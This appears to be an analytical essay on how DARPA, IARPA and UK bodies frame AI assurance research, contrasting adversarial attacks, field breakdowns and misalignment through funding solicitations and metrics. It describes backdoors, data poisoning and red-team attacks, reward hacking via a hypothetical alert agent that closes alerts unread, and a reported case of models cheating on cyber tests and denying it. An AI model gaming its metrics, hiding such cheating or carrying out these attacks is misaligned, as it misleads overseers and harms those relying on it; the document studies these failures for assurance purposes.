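# How national-security funding frames AI assurance research: enemy attack versus misalignment

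## Attack, breakdown and unintended goals: three failures that assurance research tries to rule out

AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in the conditions where people use it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US defence department's ethical principles for AI, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". Engineers set out those grounds in an assurance case. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), such a case needs a claim about what must hold, evidence from observing the system, and an argument for why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in the field. The paper focuses mainly on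 the argument, because a project can have clear claims and plenty of test data without examining whether the data support those claims in the field.

Companies have reasons to do some of this work, but *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) argues that the market will underinvest in research that is experimental or has no immediate commercial use, which leaves a gap for public funders. Several American and British bodies fund or carry out such research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies to do research for the US military. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) invests in high-risk, high-payoff research for the US intelligence agencies but does not deploy technology in the field. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which dates from January 2023,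 has a remit similar to DARPA's but belongs to the business department. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models, and the government announced its transfer to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The US standards centre CAISI, a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates commercial models for national-security risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. NIST describes these tasks in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the new name the centre had by October 2026.

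The word "assurance" covers failures with quite different causes. Kraprayoon's memo groups together attacks on AI systems, convincing but false answers, and behaviour that researchers struggle to predict. That grouping is reasonable in a request for funding, but when judging what the money buys, it helps to distinguish between attacks by outsiders, breakdowns under field conditions, and systems that work well toward a goal nobody intended.

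### The attacker

An adversary-centric framing treats assurance as defending an AI system against a hostile outside party. Defenders want adversarial robustness, meaning that the system keeps performing as intended while someone deliberately manipulates its inputs, data or tools. This work starts from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. An attacker might alter an image before a classifier processes it, or corrupt the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. IARPA calls a planted backdoor a trojan, and a "natural trojan" is a similar weakness that a model acquires from ordinary training, without anyone planting it.

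For altered inputs, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem a compact form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In the formula, *x* is an input, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, and *y* is its correct label. The attacker may add to *x* any change δ from a permitted set *S*, which commonly lets each pixel shift by no more than a small fixed amount. The loss *L* grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the attacker picks the change that makes it largest. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over examples from the data distribution *D*, and the developer chooses the model's parameters θ to make that average as small as possible.

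In practice, Mądry and colleagues used a program to simulate the attacker. It starts at a random point within *S*, takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to *S* whenever a step leaves it. The developer then trains the model on the altered inputs. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy, while their network for small colour photographs kept 46%. The problem was far from solved for photographs, but it was well posed, because anyone could attack the networks and measure the result.

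If the loss stays small for every change in *S*, no permitted attack will fool the model. This appeals to funders because it is a guarantee they can write into a contract. The guarantee has two limits. Security researchers know well that it doesn't cover an attacker who can do something outside *S*. The second limit, which gets less attention, is that the formula treats *L* as a correct statement of what people want and has no term for the possibility that the developer wrote down the wrong thing. Mądry and colleagues assume from the start that they have a suitable loss function, which is safe for handwritten digits because a person can look at a 7 and confirm that it is a 7. DARPA's *GARD*, a programme on deception of machine-learning systems, started from the same kind of attack on a classifier's inputs.

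### The breakdown in the field

A system can also fail when no enemy is attacking it. The light may change, a sensor may drift, or an operator may phrase requests in a way that no tester anticipated. In the notation above, the distribution *D* in the field differs from the one in the laboratory, while *L* stays the same. Mission reliability is how well a system does its assigned task under such conditions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* states that test evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only to the extent that the test matches real operating conditions, and that AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act over many steps, weaken that match in several ways.

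Research on mission reliability takes the task as given. An example is the newest research thrust of AI Forge, a DARPA programme on AI for national security. The GovSignals portal for the programme lists, under "AI Assurance", the question of whether one can justify continuing to trust a system for a particular mission as conditions change.

### The goal nobody intended

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from what its developers or operators intended. One form is goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people wanted. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which the objective is sound but the system learns a different goal that appears only in new situations. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for university teams that want to join the programme, uses both terms and treats them as failures of intent. It places them under "AI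 control", which it uses to mean techniques that make AI systems reliably carry out human intent.

The mathematics of misspecification comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare the true reward, which expresses what people want, with a proxy reward, which is what the developer actually wrote down or taught the system. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the total reward that it can expect to collect. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ such that

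$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from π to π′ then improves the score on the stated measure but worsens it on the intended one. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic therefore earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 versus 0), even though it is worth less to the owner (1 versus 2). If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and forgets only the kitchen, no such reversal is possible. A crude reward can therefore be harmless, but it is hard to tell by looking which ones are.

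Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions avoid hackability only when one of them is constant, scoring every action alike. However, hackability requires only that some pair of policies exist that the two functions rank in opposite orders. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we cannot tell from hackability whether training will produce a beneficial or harmful policy, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definitions conservative. In earlier experiments that Skalse and colleagues review, optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, and in some studies both rewards rose together for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), this happens because a proxy may track the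 true reward among the behaviours that a system starts with, but hard optimisation can destroy that correlation and leave the system worse than before training.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the developer has written the reward correctly. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a game-playing agent remained skilled at solving levels when given new ones, but did not pursue the goal of collecting coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the failure by three conditions. The system must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, and its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. The definition does not require that the system "want" anything or represent a goal internally.

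The best reason I find in the literature for separating unintended goals from ordinary unreliability is that the remedies can conflict. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world responds to its actions and another of what counts as good. If the agent makes mistakes in new surroundings, a better model of the world will probably help. If its model of what is good has a systematic bias, the same improvement may do harm, because the agent now plans more competently toward the wrong end. In practice the two failures are harder to tell apart, since a wrong goal often leads to a failure of capability too, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes, and an observer may not know which one to blame.

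### An alert system that nobody can fool

The following example and its numbers are invented. A government agency's network produces 1,000 security alerts, ten of which come from real intrusions. An AI agent examines the logs behind each alert, then closes the alert or passes it to a human analyst. The agency trains the agent on one score, the number of alerts it closes per hour. The agency also hires a team to attack the agent with 200 doctored alerts, which contain forged addresses or instructions hidden in the log text. An attack succeeds if the doctoring changes what the agent does with the alert.

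| Version of the agent | Time per alert | Alerts closed per hour (rounded) | Real intrusions passed to an analyst | Attacks withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 seconds | 20 | 8 of 10 | 170 of 200 |
| Second | 90 seconds | 40 | 9 of 10 | 186 of 200 |
| Third | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 0 of 10 | 200 of 200 |

Between the first version and the second, training improves the agent as the agency hoped. The agent stops repeating searches and catches one more intrusion. The third version works faster by closing every alert without opening it. Its score is thirty times that of the second version, but it has no value to the agency, which is the reversal in the formula of Skalse and colleagues.

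The third version's fault also gives it a perfect record against attack, because an agent that reads nothing cannot be fooled by anything written in an alert. If the loss is the time spent per alert, no change to the input can raise it. The attacker's maximum in the formula of Mądry and colleagues therefore equals the ordinary loss, so the agent is as robust as possible by that standard.

A more careful team would catch the fault by checking each decision against the truth, since the third version would miss ten intrusions before anyone had doctored anything. But then the list of correct answers exposes the fault, and the attacks add nothing. By supplying that list, somebody has put the intended goal back into the test. Where people can draw up such a list easily, competent testing removes unintended goals. The hard cases are those where nobody can, such as long research projects or plans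 whose results take months to appear.

A breakdown in the field would look different to the agency. If an update changed the log format so that the agent could no longer read half the alerts, closures per hour would fall and someone would call the supplier. When the agent closes alerts unread, closures per hour rise, so nobody has a reason to call.

Suppose the agency now repairs the score so that it rewards only correct decisions, but every real intrusion in the training data took place at night. The agent learns to pass on night-time alerts and close the rest, so it misses the first intrusion that comes at noon. Its behaviour could mean that it has learned a wrong goal or that it is just a poor detector, a difficulty that *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* raises.

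Real systems do take such shortcuts. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (July 2026) reported that all five models the UK AI Security Institute tested for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### What it would take to show steering

A funder steers research when it causes researchers to study different problems than they otherwise would have. DARPA openly hopes to do this. The AI Forge guide states that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities that national security needs. That statement doesn't show whether the steering works, and the direction of any steering matters as much as whether it happens. A security framing, which justifies AI research by national security, does not require anyone to study attackers. An agency could fund work on unintended goals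 because an agent with the wrong goal would endanger a mission. The worry that defence money draws research away from misalignment contains three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Selection concerns which problems get money. The main evidence is awards and budgets, followed by solicitations, the public documents in which an agency states the problem, the metrics and the rules for proposals. Anyone counting projects has to sort them by the failure each one studies, because labels such as "assurance" and "robustness" fit all the failures above. Even if most projects studied the same failure, that would show only what these agencies funded, and other funders may support work on the other failures.

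Displacement, in which researchers leave other problems when the money arrives, is much harder to establish. A laboratory that takes a defence grant for work on backdoors may have planned that work anyway, or may hire new people for it and keep its other projects going. A good study would follow the same researchers before and after an award and compare them with similar researchers who did not receive one, ideally applicants who narrowly missed. Without such a comparison, a rise in papers on attacks after a rise in funding for that research could mean that the funding changed what researchers worked on, or that agencies and researchers had noticed the same problem at the same time.

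Formulation concerns whether a programme defines its problem so that unintended goals cannot appear in it. The test is whether the third version of the alert agent would pass the programme's metrics. If it would, the programme cannot detect misalignment, however many researchers it employs and whatever they would otherwise have done. Worst-case mathematics does not require such a formulation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that trains a system against a set of plausible rewards. This places the uncertainty in the objective, whereas Mądry and colleagues placed it in the input. A funder could ask for either. A narrow formulation may also do little harm if its products are useful elsewhere, so the claim needs technical evidence as well as the documents, such as evidence on whether a detector built to find planted backdoors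 also finds a goal that a model learned by itself.

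## What US defence and intelligence agencies asked researchers to solve

Bruce Draper, who ran GARD for most of its life, said in the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *How to secure AI systems* that DARPA's programme managers stay for no more than five years. A manager therefore has to turn a concern fairly quickly into a solicitation that outside teams can follow, with technical areas, numerical targets and somebody to check the results. GARD's public record runs from the first manager's worry to the handover to a military office, and includes the point at which DARPA decided what kind of failure the researchers would study.

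### GARD: from a road sign to a set of targets

Hava Siegelmann, who set up the programme, said in DARPA's launch statement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that the field had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities", particularly the ways someone might alter, corrupt or deceive a machine-learning system. The statement gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

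DARPA's 2019 solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, confined the programme to attacks that make a system behave incorrectly by manipulating its inputs. It set this limit under "Program Focus", before describing any technical area. The attacker's knowledge and methods could vary. An attacker might know every weight in a network, might only be able to send it inputs and read the answers, or might have no access at all and try an attack built on another model. The attack might poison the training data, change the pixels of a picture or put a sticker on a real street sign. A government evaluator would later combine such options into test scenarios, each of which had to have an attacker and its own threat model.

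DARPA split the technical work between theory, defences and testing. Theorists were to find out what makes a system vulnerable, which situations can be defended at all, and how much computing a defence requires. Other teams were to build working defences, which DARPA called the heart of the programme. These had to protect systems that handle still images and also sound or video, and to cover tasks beyond labelling pictures, such as locating an object. Another team would build a testbed for attacking the defences. DARPA would not let an organisation that won work on theory or defences also build the testbed, and it did not open the evaluator's job to bidders. This separation is good practice because it stops teams from evaluating their own work. But an independent evaluator still has to use DARPA's threat model, so it can only report how well the teams solved the problem DARPA set.

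Success had a formula. Let *N* be a system's accuracy when nobody attacks it and *P* its accuracy under attack with no defence. Let *B* be its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, such as the training method of Mądry and colleagues, and *M* its accuracy under attack with the new GARD defence. DARPA used two ratios:

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P},\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

DFOM, the "defense figure of merit", is the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that the new defence restores. DIBD is the new defence's gain in accuracy divided by the existing defence's gain. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, the existing defence brings it back to 30% and the new one to 70%. DFOM is then 60/80, or 0.75, and DIBD is 60/20, or 3. For images, a defence with these scores would pass GARD's second phase but fail its third.

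| Type of input | Phase 1 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

A defended system under attack will rarely outperform an undefended system that is not under attack, so DIBD can reach the target of 100 only if the existing defence recovers 1% or less of the performance lost to the attack. DARPA must have expected existing defences for sound and video to recover almost nothing.

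All four letters stand for accuracy measured against a list of correct answers, so the metric can't test the list itself. The hypothetical security agent described earlier closes every alert unread, so doctoring an alert never changes what it does. *N* therefore equals *P*, and DFOM divides by zero. *N* alone would not reveal the problem either, because the agent correctly closes 990 false alerts and misses ten intrusions, which is 99% accuracy. An evaluator would have to look at the ten misses separately. Being unable to test the list of correct answers probably mattered little in GARD's own tests, since people seldom disagree about whether a picture shows a stop sign.

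DARPA also said it would not fund work on data theft, ordinary cybersecurity, methods that only detect attacks, or military systems and datasets. It excluded general robustness to noise, reasoning that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. That rules out most failures in deployed systems, although DARPA had written in its introduction that it also wanted systems to withstand the disturbances of real operation. "Agent models" were out of scope unless a proposer could show that they helped with deception attacks, and defences for highly autonomous systems were optional. The list does not mention unintended goals, which the programme's focus on attacks had already excluded.

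Draper made the same distinction when an interviewer from the Open Source Initiative asked whether GARD also looked at dangerous uses of AI. "We're not concentrating in this particular program, on systems that work well," he answered, and he left the question of where to use such systems to regulators and policy experts. This separates systems that an adversary has broken from systems that work and need no more engineering, and it leaves no place for an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Draper was answering a question about misuse, so it would be unfair to treat his remark as a full theory of AI risk, but it matches the solicitation.

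### The software and its military customer

GARD's most lasting product may be its software. DARPA (2021) describes Armory as a testbed that runs known attacks against a defence under repeatable conditions, mainly for people who test systems that others have built. Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences for developers that began outside GARD and that the programme set out to develop further. GARD researchers also published APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that confuse object detectors. Google Research added a set of defences it knew to be broken, so that others could practise finding out why.

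That last contribution addressed a weakness in GARD. The programme relied on published attacks, and DARPA put the invention of new ones out of scope for its teams. A defence that does well against published attacks may still fail against one designed specifically to defeat it.

In one of Armory's baseline tests, a detector that used colour and depth images had an average precision of 0.78 on clean scenes, and an adversarial patch cut that to 0.20. With a baseline defence, the detector scored 0.82 on clean scenes and 0.05 under attack. *B* is therefore lower than *P*, so DIBD is negative for any new defence that helps. Other baseline runs gave mixed results. All these runs were reference points for later work, so they do not measure how good GARD's best defences became.

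In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that DARPA had provided some of the GARD tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon had created in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the tools could now be adapted to military needs. Adapting them could add military data and tasks, but the tools would still measure resistance to an attacker.

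About a year before the programme was due to end, Draper said of the guarantee in its name that practice was ahead of theory. Cryptographers can relate key length to the protection it gives, and he thought defenders of AI had no equivalent. He did not expect any single defence to last for ever.

### Did the attacker exist?

Seven months before the solicitation, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had questioned the premise of much work in this field in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that most papers on defence gave the attacker the same task as in the formula of Mądry and colleagues, which was to make a small change to an example drawn at random from the data. Well over fifty papers used these rules. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change nobody could notice, and could not find a convincing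 one.

Gilmer and colleagues noted that someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can knock over the stop sign. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Designers must prepare for missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them down. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny malicious changes but reads ordinary signs less well. They pointed out that real attackers rarely limit themselves to such small changes. For example, people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture, which their viewers don't mind, and spammers compose their images from scratch.

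DARPA met part of this objection in GARD's design. It asked for physical attacks and for attackers with limited knowledge and computing power, required researchers proposing theoretical work to explain why their scenarios were realistic, and complained that existing evaluations had little to do with security. Draper answered that real attacks had already happened. He said malware writers had fooled a commercial AI-based malware detector as early as 2017 and then attacked its customers. This is a good reason to worry about attackers, but it does little to justify the research that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. They had already accepted that malware was a real threat, but objected that malware writers can rewrite their code freely and have no reason to keep their changes small.

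A better reply is Draper's argument that it makes sense to build defences for AI before attacks become common, because people networked the world's computers before thinking about malicious use and defenders have been catching up ever since. This justifies early work on security but doesn't help researchers decide which attacks to prepare for. Others study small changes to inputs to learn how models generalise, with no attacker in mind. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to this work as long as it was not called security.

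In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the solicitation for a new programme, DARPA wrote that earlier research on attacking AI often assumed direct access to a model's inputs and weights, which an enemy on a battlefield would not have. The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), stated in slides of the same title that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. DARPA responded by funding more realistic attacks. It asked researchers to equip a red team, a group that plays the enemy, with physical objects, hacking tools and electronic warfare as well as altered inputs. The red team gets no passwords or model weights in advance. It first tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle and then to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions.

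The score in SABER belongs to the attackers:

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}.$$

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights θ add up to one. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, *P* is 0.5. If *T* is 0.4, *C* is 0.3 and the weights are equal, the denominator is 0.4 and the score is 2.5. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% over nine months of experiments, so the denominator in this example would have to fall to about 0.29.

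SABER takes the mission as given even more plainly than GARD did. It defines the ground vehicle's performance, *P*, as average speed on the way to a destination, so an attack that made the vehicle drive faster and less safely, without crashing it, would raise *P* and count against the red team. Speed is a proxy, and nobody in the programme is assigned to examine what it leaves out. DARPA also restricted SABER mainly to models that interpret sensor data, leaving out generative models, because it expected sensor-data models to spread soonest in military systems. That restriction is sensible for a two-year programme about near-term equipment, but it excludes the agents in which an unintended goal would matter most.

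### Programmes without an enemy

Three other DARPA programmes concern assurance but do not focus mainly on attackers, so the security framing does not always lead to research on enemies.

Assured Autonomy, which DARPA announced in 2017, covered vehicles and other machines with learned components. Its researchers developed ways to check a component against stated safety requirements, to detect during operation when conditions differed from those the evidence covered, and to update the assurance case as a system learned. One test case was software that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. The engineers supplied the requirement, and the researchers studied whether the system would keep meeting it.

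DARPA's AI Quantified programme addresses a more general problem. According to *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), nobody can yet guarantee what an AI system can do, or when and why an ability will fail to appear. For example, DARPA (2024) noted that nothing guarantees a correct answer from a chatbot. The programme tests whether mathematics and better measurement can provide such guarantees. Its researchers work on single problems, classes of problems, or model architectures. The architecture work aims to choose the model that will do best on a given class of problems. For single problems, a method must predict, to within 5%, a model's score on tests it hasn't yet taken, given some of its other results.

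This is somewhat relevant to unintended goals, because a method that could forecast bad behaviour in new situations would be useful whatever caused the behaviour. But DARPA told proposers to draw the problems from existing evaluations wherever relevant, so the programme mostly relies on other people's decisions about what counts as a good answer. If an agency had scored the alert agent on closures per hour, a perfect AI Quantified method would correctly predict 1,200 closures an hour, but not whether the agent was right to close those alerts.

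Here too, DARPA did not let any organisation win both the mathematical work and the job of evaluating it at scale. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) put the company's contract for an evaluation framework and testing at $3.7 million.

DARPA invited proposals for CLARA, the newest of the three, on 10 February 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, software that derives conclusions from explicit rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that the military wants this because machine learning on its own is hard to explain and verify, which slows its adoption for critical tasks. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering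 (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026) described the work to prospective bidders as exploratory research into new foundations. DARPA (2026) later moved the target start date to 22 June.

CLARA has an unusually strict definition of assurance. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) repeats that it means "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on logical proofs and "vetted" building blocks. A proof establishes that a conclusion follows from the rules, even if the rules leave out something people care about. Vetting gives a person a chance to notice the omission, and a readable rule is easier to question than a million weights. One prospective bidder asked whether the proofs would be enough to show that people can understand the system, or whether teams should prepare for research with human subjects. DARPA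 replied that only the teams doing independent verification might need to plan for the ethics review that such research requires, so the research teams can deliver an explanation without testing it on people.

### When the intention itself is uncertain

Two further programmes do study human intentions, and they use ideas close to "alignment", though not in the sense used in the technical literature on this subject. In the Moment, which DARPA began in 2022, concerns decisions on which trusted experts disagree, such as whom to treat first after a mass-casualty attack. Its researchers identify the attributes that shape an expert's choices, put an algorithm through similar scenarios, and measure how closely the algorithm's choices match the expert's profile. They call this match alignment. They then examine whether people are more willing to hand decisions to an algorithm that matches them well.

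A high score means the algorithm chose as the expert would have in the test scenarios, but a system with a misgeneralised goal might do the same. In the Moment still goes further than GARD or SABER because finding out what people want is part of the research.

ASIMOV is a 2024 DARPA programme on the ethics of using autonomous weapons and other military systems. DARPA asked researchers for benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a system is to act in it according to military values. Alignment here would mean conformity with values the armed forces have already stated. The difficulty is turning those values into tests, which is a version of the misspecification problem. However, the programme concerns ethical performance, not goals that arise during training.

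The Pentagon's own policy is broader than most of these programmes. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, defines failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include enemy hacking, jamming and decoys, as well as human error, software faults and unanticipated situations. The main outcome it is meant to prevent is an unintended engagement, in which a weapon strikes people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to hit. A weapon that had learned the wrong goal would clearly fall under this policy. DARPA justified AI Quantified in similar terms, as a way to reduce the probability and consequences of failure. DARPA therefore chose, programme by programme, to restrict GARD and SABER to deliberate attacks, and IARPA made a similar choice in TrojAI when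 it asked for detectors of backdoors that somebody had planted.

### How far solicitations can serve as evidence

These documents are strong evidence of how the agencies formulated the problems, because they contain the metrics. GARD's main ratio would be undefined for the alert agent that reads nothing, and under SABER's metrics that agent would count as impossible to degrade. The methods sought by AI Quantified could show that the agent is consistent if the agency supplied the wrong score, and so could CLARA's if the agency supplied the wrong rules. Only In the Moment and ASIMOV require researchers to work out what the people in charge want.

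The solicitations are weaker evidence of how agencies divided their funding. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports that the agency has spent more than $2 billion on its AI Next campaign since 2018 and has more than 30 programmes exploring AI techniques. A handful of programmes chosen because they concern assurance cannot show what share of that money went to each kind of failure. A solicitation also records what an agency wanted before it read any proposals. DARPA told bidders for AI Quantified that they could follow any approach likely to succeed, so a funded team may have studied something the programme manager had not considered.

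A solicitation cannot show whether funding drew researchers away from other work, because it does not record what the winners would otherwise have done. GARD cannot have started the rush of research on defences against small changes to inputs, however. Gilmer and colleagues could already cite some seventy papers on such defences by July 2018, and DARPA itself described a rapidly growing field when it opened GARD in February 2019. GARD may still have kept researchers in the field for longer than they would otherwise have stayed.

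## AI Forge: a 2026 defence program that names misalignment

AI Forge began as one sentence in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The sentence, which DARPA quotes in its guide for university teams, calls for a DARPA-led programme to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Interpretability means making an AI system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people. DARPA was to work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds university research. The sentence does not define "AI control systems", so DARPA could have created another programme about attackers. Instead, it used the phrase to include misalignment, which GARD and SABER had left out.

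### From one sentence to 129 universities

DARPA worked out the research problems largely at a workshop in January 2026. Eight frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, took part alongside the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), by the programme's manager, also lists NSF and NIST as participants. DARPA's accounts do not list any universities, although universities will do the research. The problem statements therefore came mainly from frontier AI companies and agencies that want to use their technology, with some help from the people who wrote the Action Plan. According to DARPA, the workshop reached a consensus on the challenges, several of which concern systems that pursue the wrong goal. This is evidence against the suspicion that security officials will not accept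 unintended goals as their problem.

On 1 June 2026 DARPA released the guide, with fifteen research challenges, and asked universities to describe what they could contribute. Universities had three weeks to answer the formal request, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026). DARPA planned projects of up to a year, costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, and expected to make several awards a year.

DARPA later reported nearly 130 responses and took them as confirmation of an "urgent, nationwide demand". That reads a lot into them, since each university could send only one response, of no more than eight pages, without committing to anything. The responses show that many universities would like to be considered for the money, but not what their researchers would study if it came without conditions.

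More usefully, the request required each university to rank interpretability, control and robustness by its own interest and explain the ranking. If DARPA published those rankings next to its awards, outsiders could check whether it mostly funds the areas that universities already preferred. The evidence would be imperfect, since a university hoping for a grant may rank the areas as it thinks the sponsor would.

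DARPA had said that a nonprofit would administer the programme. GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, says in *About AI Forge* that Riverside Research issues the calls for proposals and negotiates the contracts. A governing council, which DARPA leads with NSF as co-lead, invites some teams to present their ideas and then picks the winners. Frontier companies form a scientific advisory board. The programme gives researchers computing power and credits for using the companies' models. Projects last twelve months, and the first cycle capped each project's budget for salaries, overhead and other costs at $1.5 million. Teams estimate their computing needs separately.

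Neither DARPA's nor GovSignals' public account of the programme lists any awards. GovSignals counts 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes, but the count is undated and may miss a recently signed contract. In October 2026 the Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, announced an agreement with NSF that listed "AI Forge ($40 million)" among their shared interests. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the announcement as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. It doesn't specify the period the $40 million covers or which agency will pay. At the first cycle's cap, that sum would fund 26 projects, before any spending on administration or computing. If NSF pays its part from funds that would otherwise have supported general computing research, AI Forge will move that money to problems that the security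 agencies helped to choose.

### Fifteen challenges, sorted by what goes wrong

DARPA groups its challenges into the research areas of interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Each area could deal with more than one kind of failure, so the table below sorts the challenges by the source of the failure DARPA describes. "Attacker" means a hostile party causes the failure, "system" means it arises in the AI system or its training, and "either" means the description fits both. The sorting is an interpretation, not DARPA's own.

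| Challenge (title shortened) | What goes wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | | |
| 1. Causal interpretability | A system departs from its expected performance and nobody can identify the internal cause | System |
| 2. Long-horizon failures | A failure emerges after many steps, from drift, an earlier interaction or an outside input | Either |
| 3. Automated interpretability | Automatic explanations read well but misdescribe the model | System |
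| 4. Interpretability of agents | An agent reasons badly, plans poorly or uses its tools unsafely | System |
| 5. Evaluation for scientific discovery | AI-generated science contains errors that human experts struggle to find | System |
| **Control** | | |
| 1. Steerability | The training objective misses what people wanted, or the system fails in a new situation | System |
| 2. Provenance | A flawed component, dataset or update passes its faults on to other systems | Either |
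| 3. Sandboxing | An agent's learned goals differ from what its operator intends | System |
| 4. Runtime control | An agent departs from its operator's intent, for whatever reason | Either |
| 5. Predictive evaluation | An agent recognises a test and games it | System |
| **Adversarial robustness** | | |
| 1. Training data | Someone plants malicious data | Attacker |
| 2. Interactive systems | An opponent probes a system repeatedly and adapts | Attacker |
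| 3. Multi-agent systems | An opponent subverts some of the agents in a group | Attacker |
| 4. Continual learning | An opponent poisons the data from which a deployed system keeps learning | Attacker |
| 5. Benchmarks | Existing tests do not reflect how attackers operate | Attacker |

Seven challenges concern the system itself, five concern an attacker, and three could concern either. The last three are judgement calls. In one, the "external input" that leads to a late failure may or may not be hostile. In the provenance challenge, DARPA describes only accidents, but some of the measures it wants, such as cryptographic signing, also protect against tampering. In the runtime challenge, it does not say why the agent misbehaved. Counting an attacker only where DARPA mentions one would give ten challenges about the system and five about attackers. On either count, attackers account for a third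 of the list, all in the robustness thrust.

The seven challenges about the system still mix breakdowns with unintended goals. A model that gives misleading explanations or an agent that plans poorly may just be unreliable. DARPA clearly describes systems with the wrong goal, or systems that deceive their testers, in only three of the fifteen challenges: steerability, sandboxing and predictive evaluation. More of the challenges concern attackers, but a researcher who studies misalignment could apply openly under any of these three.

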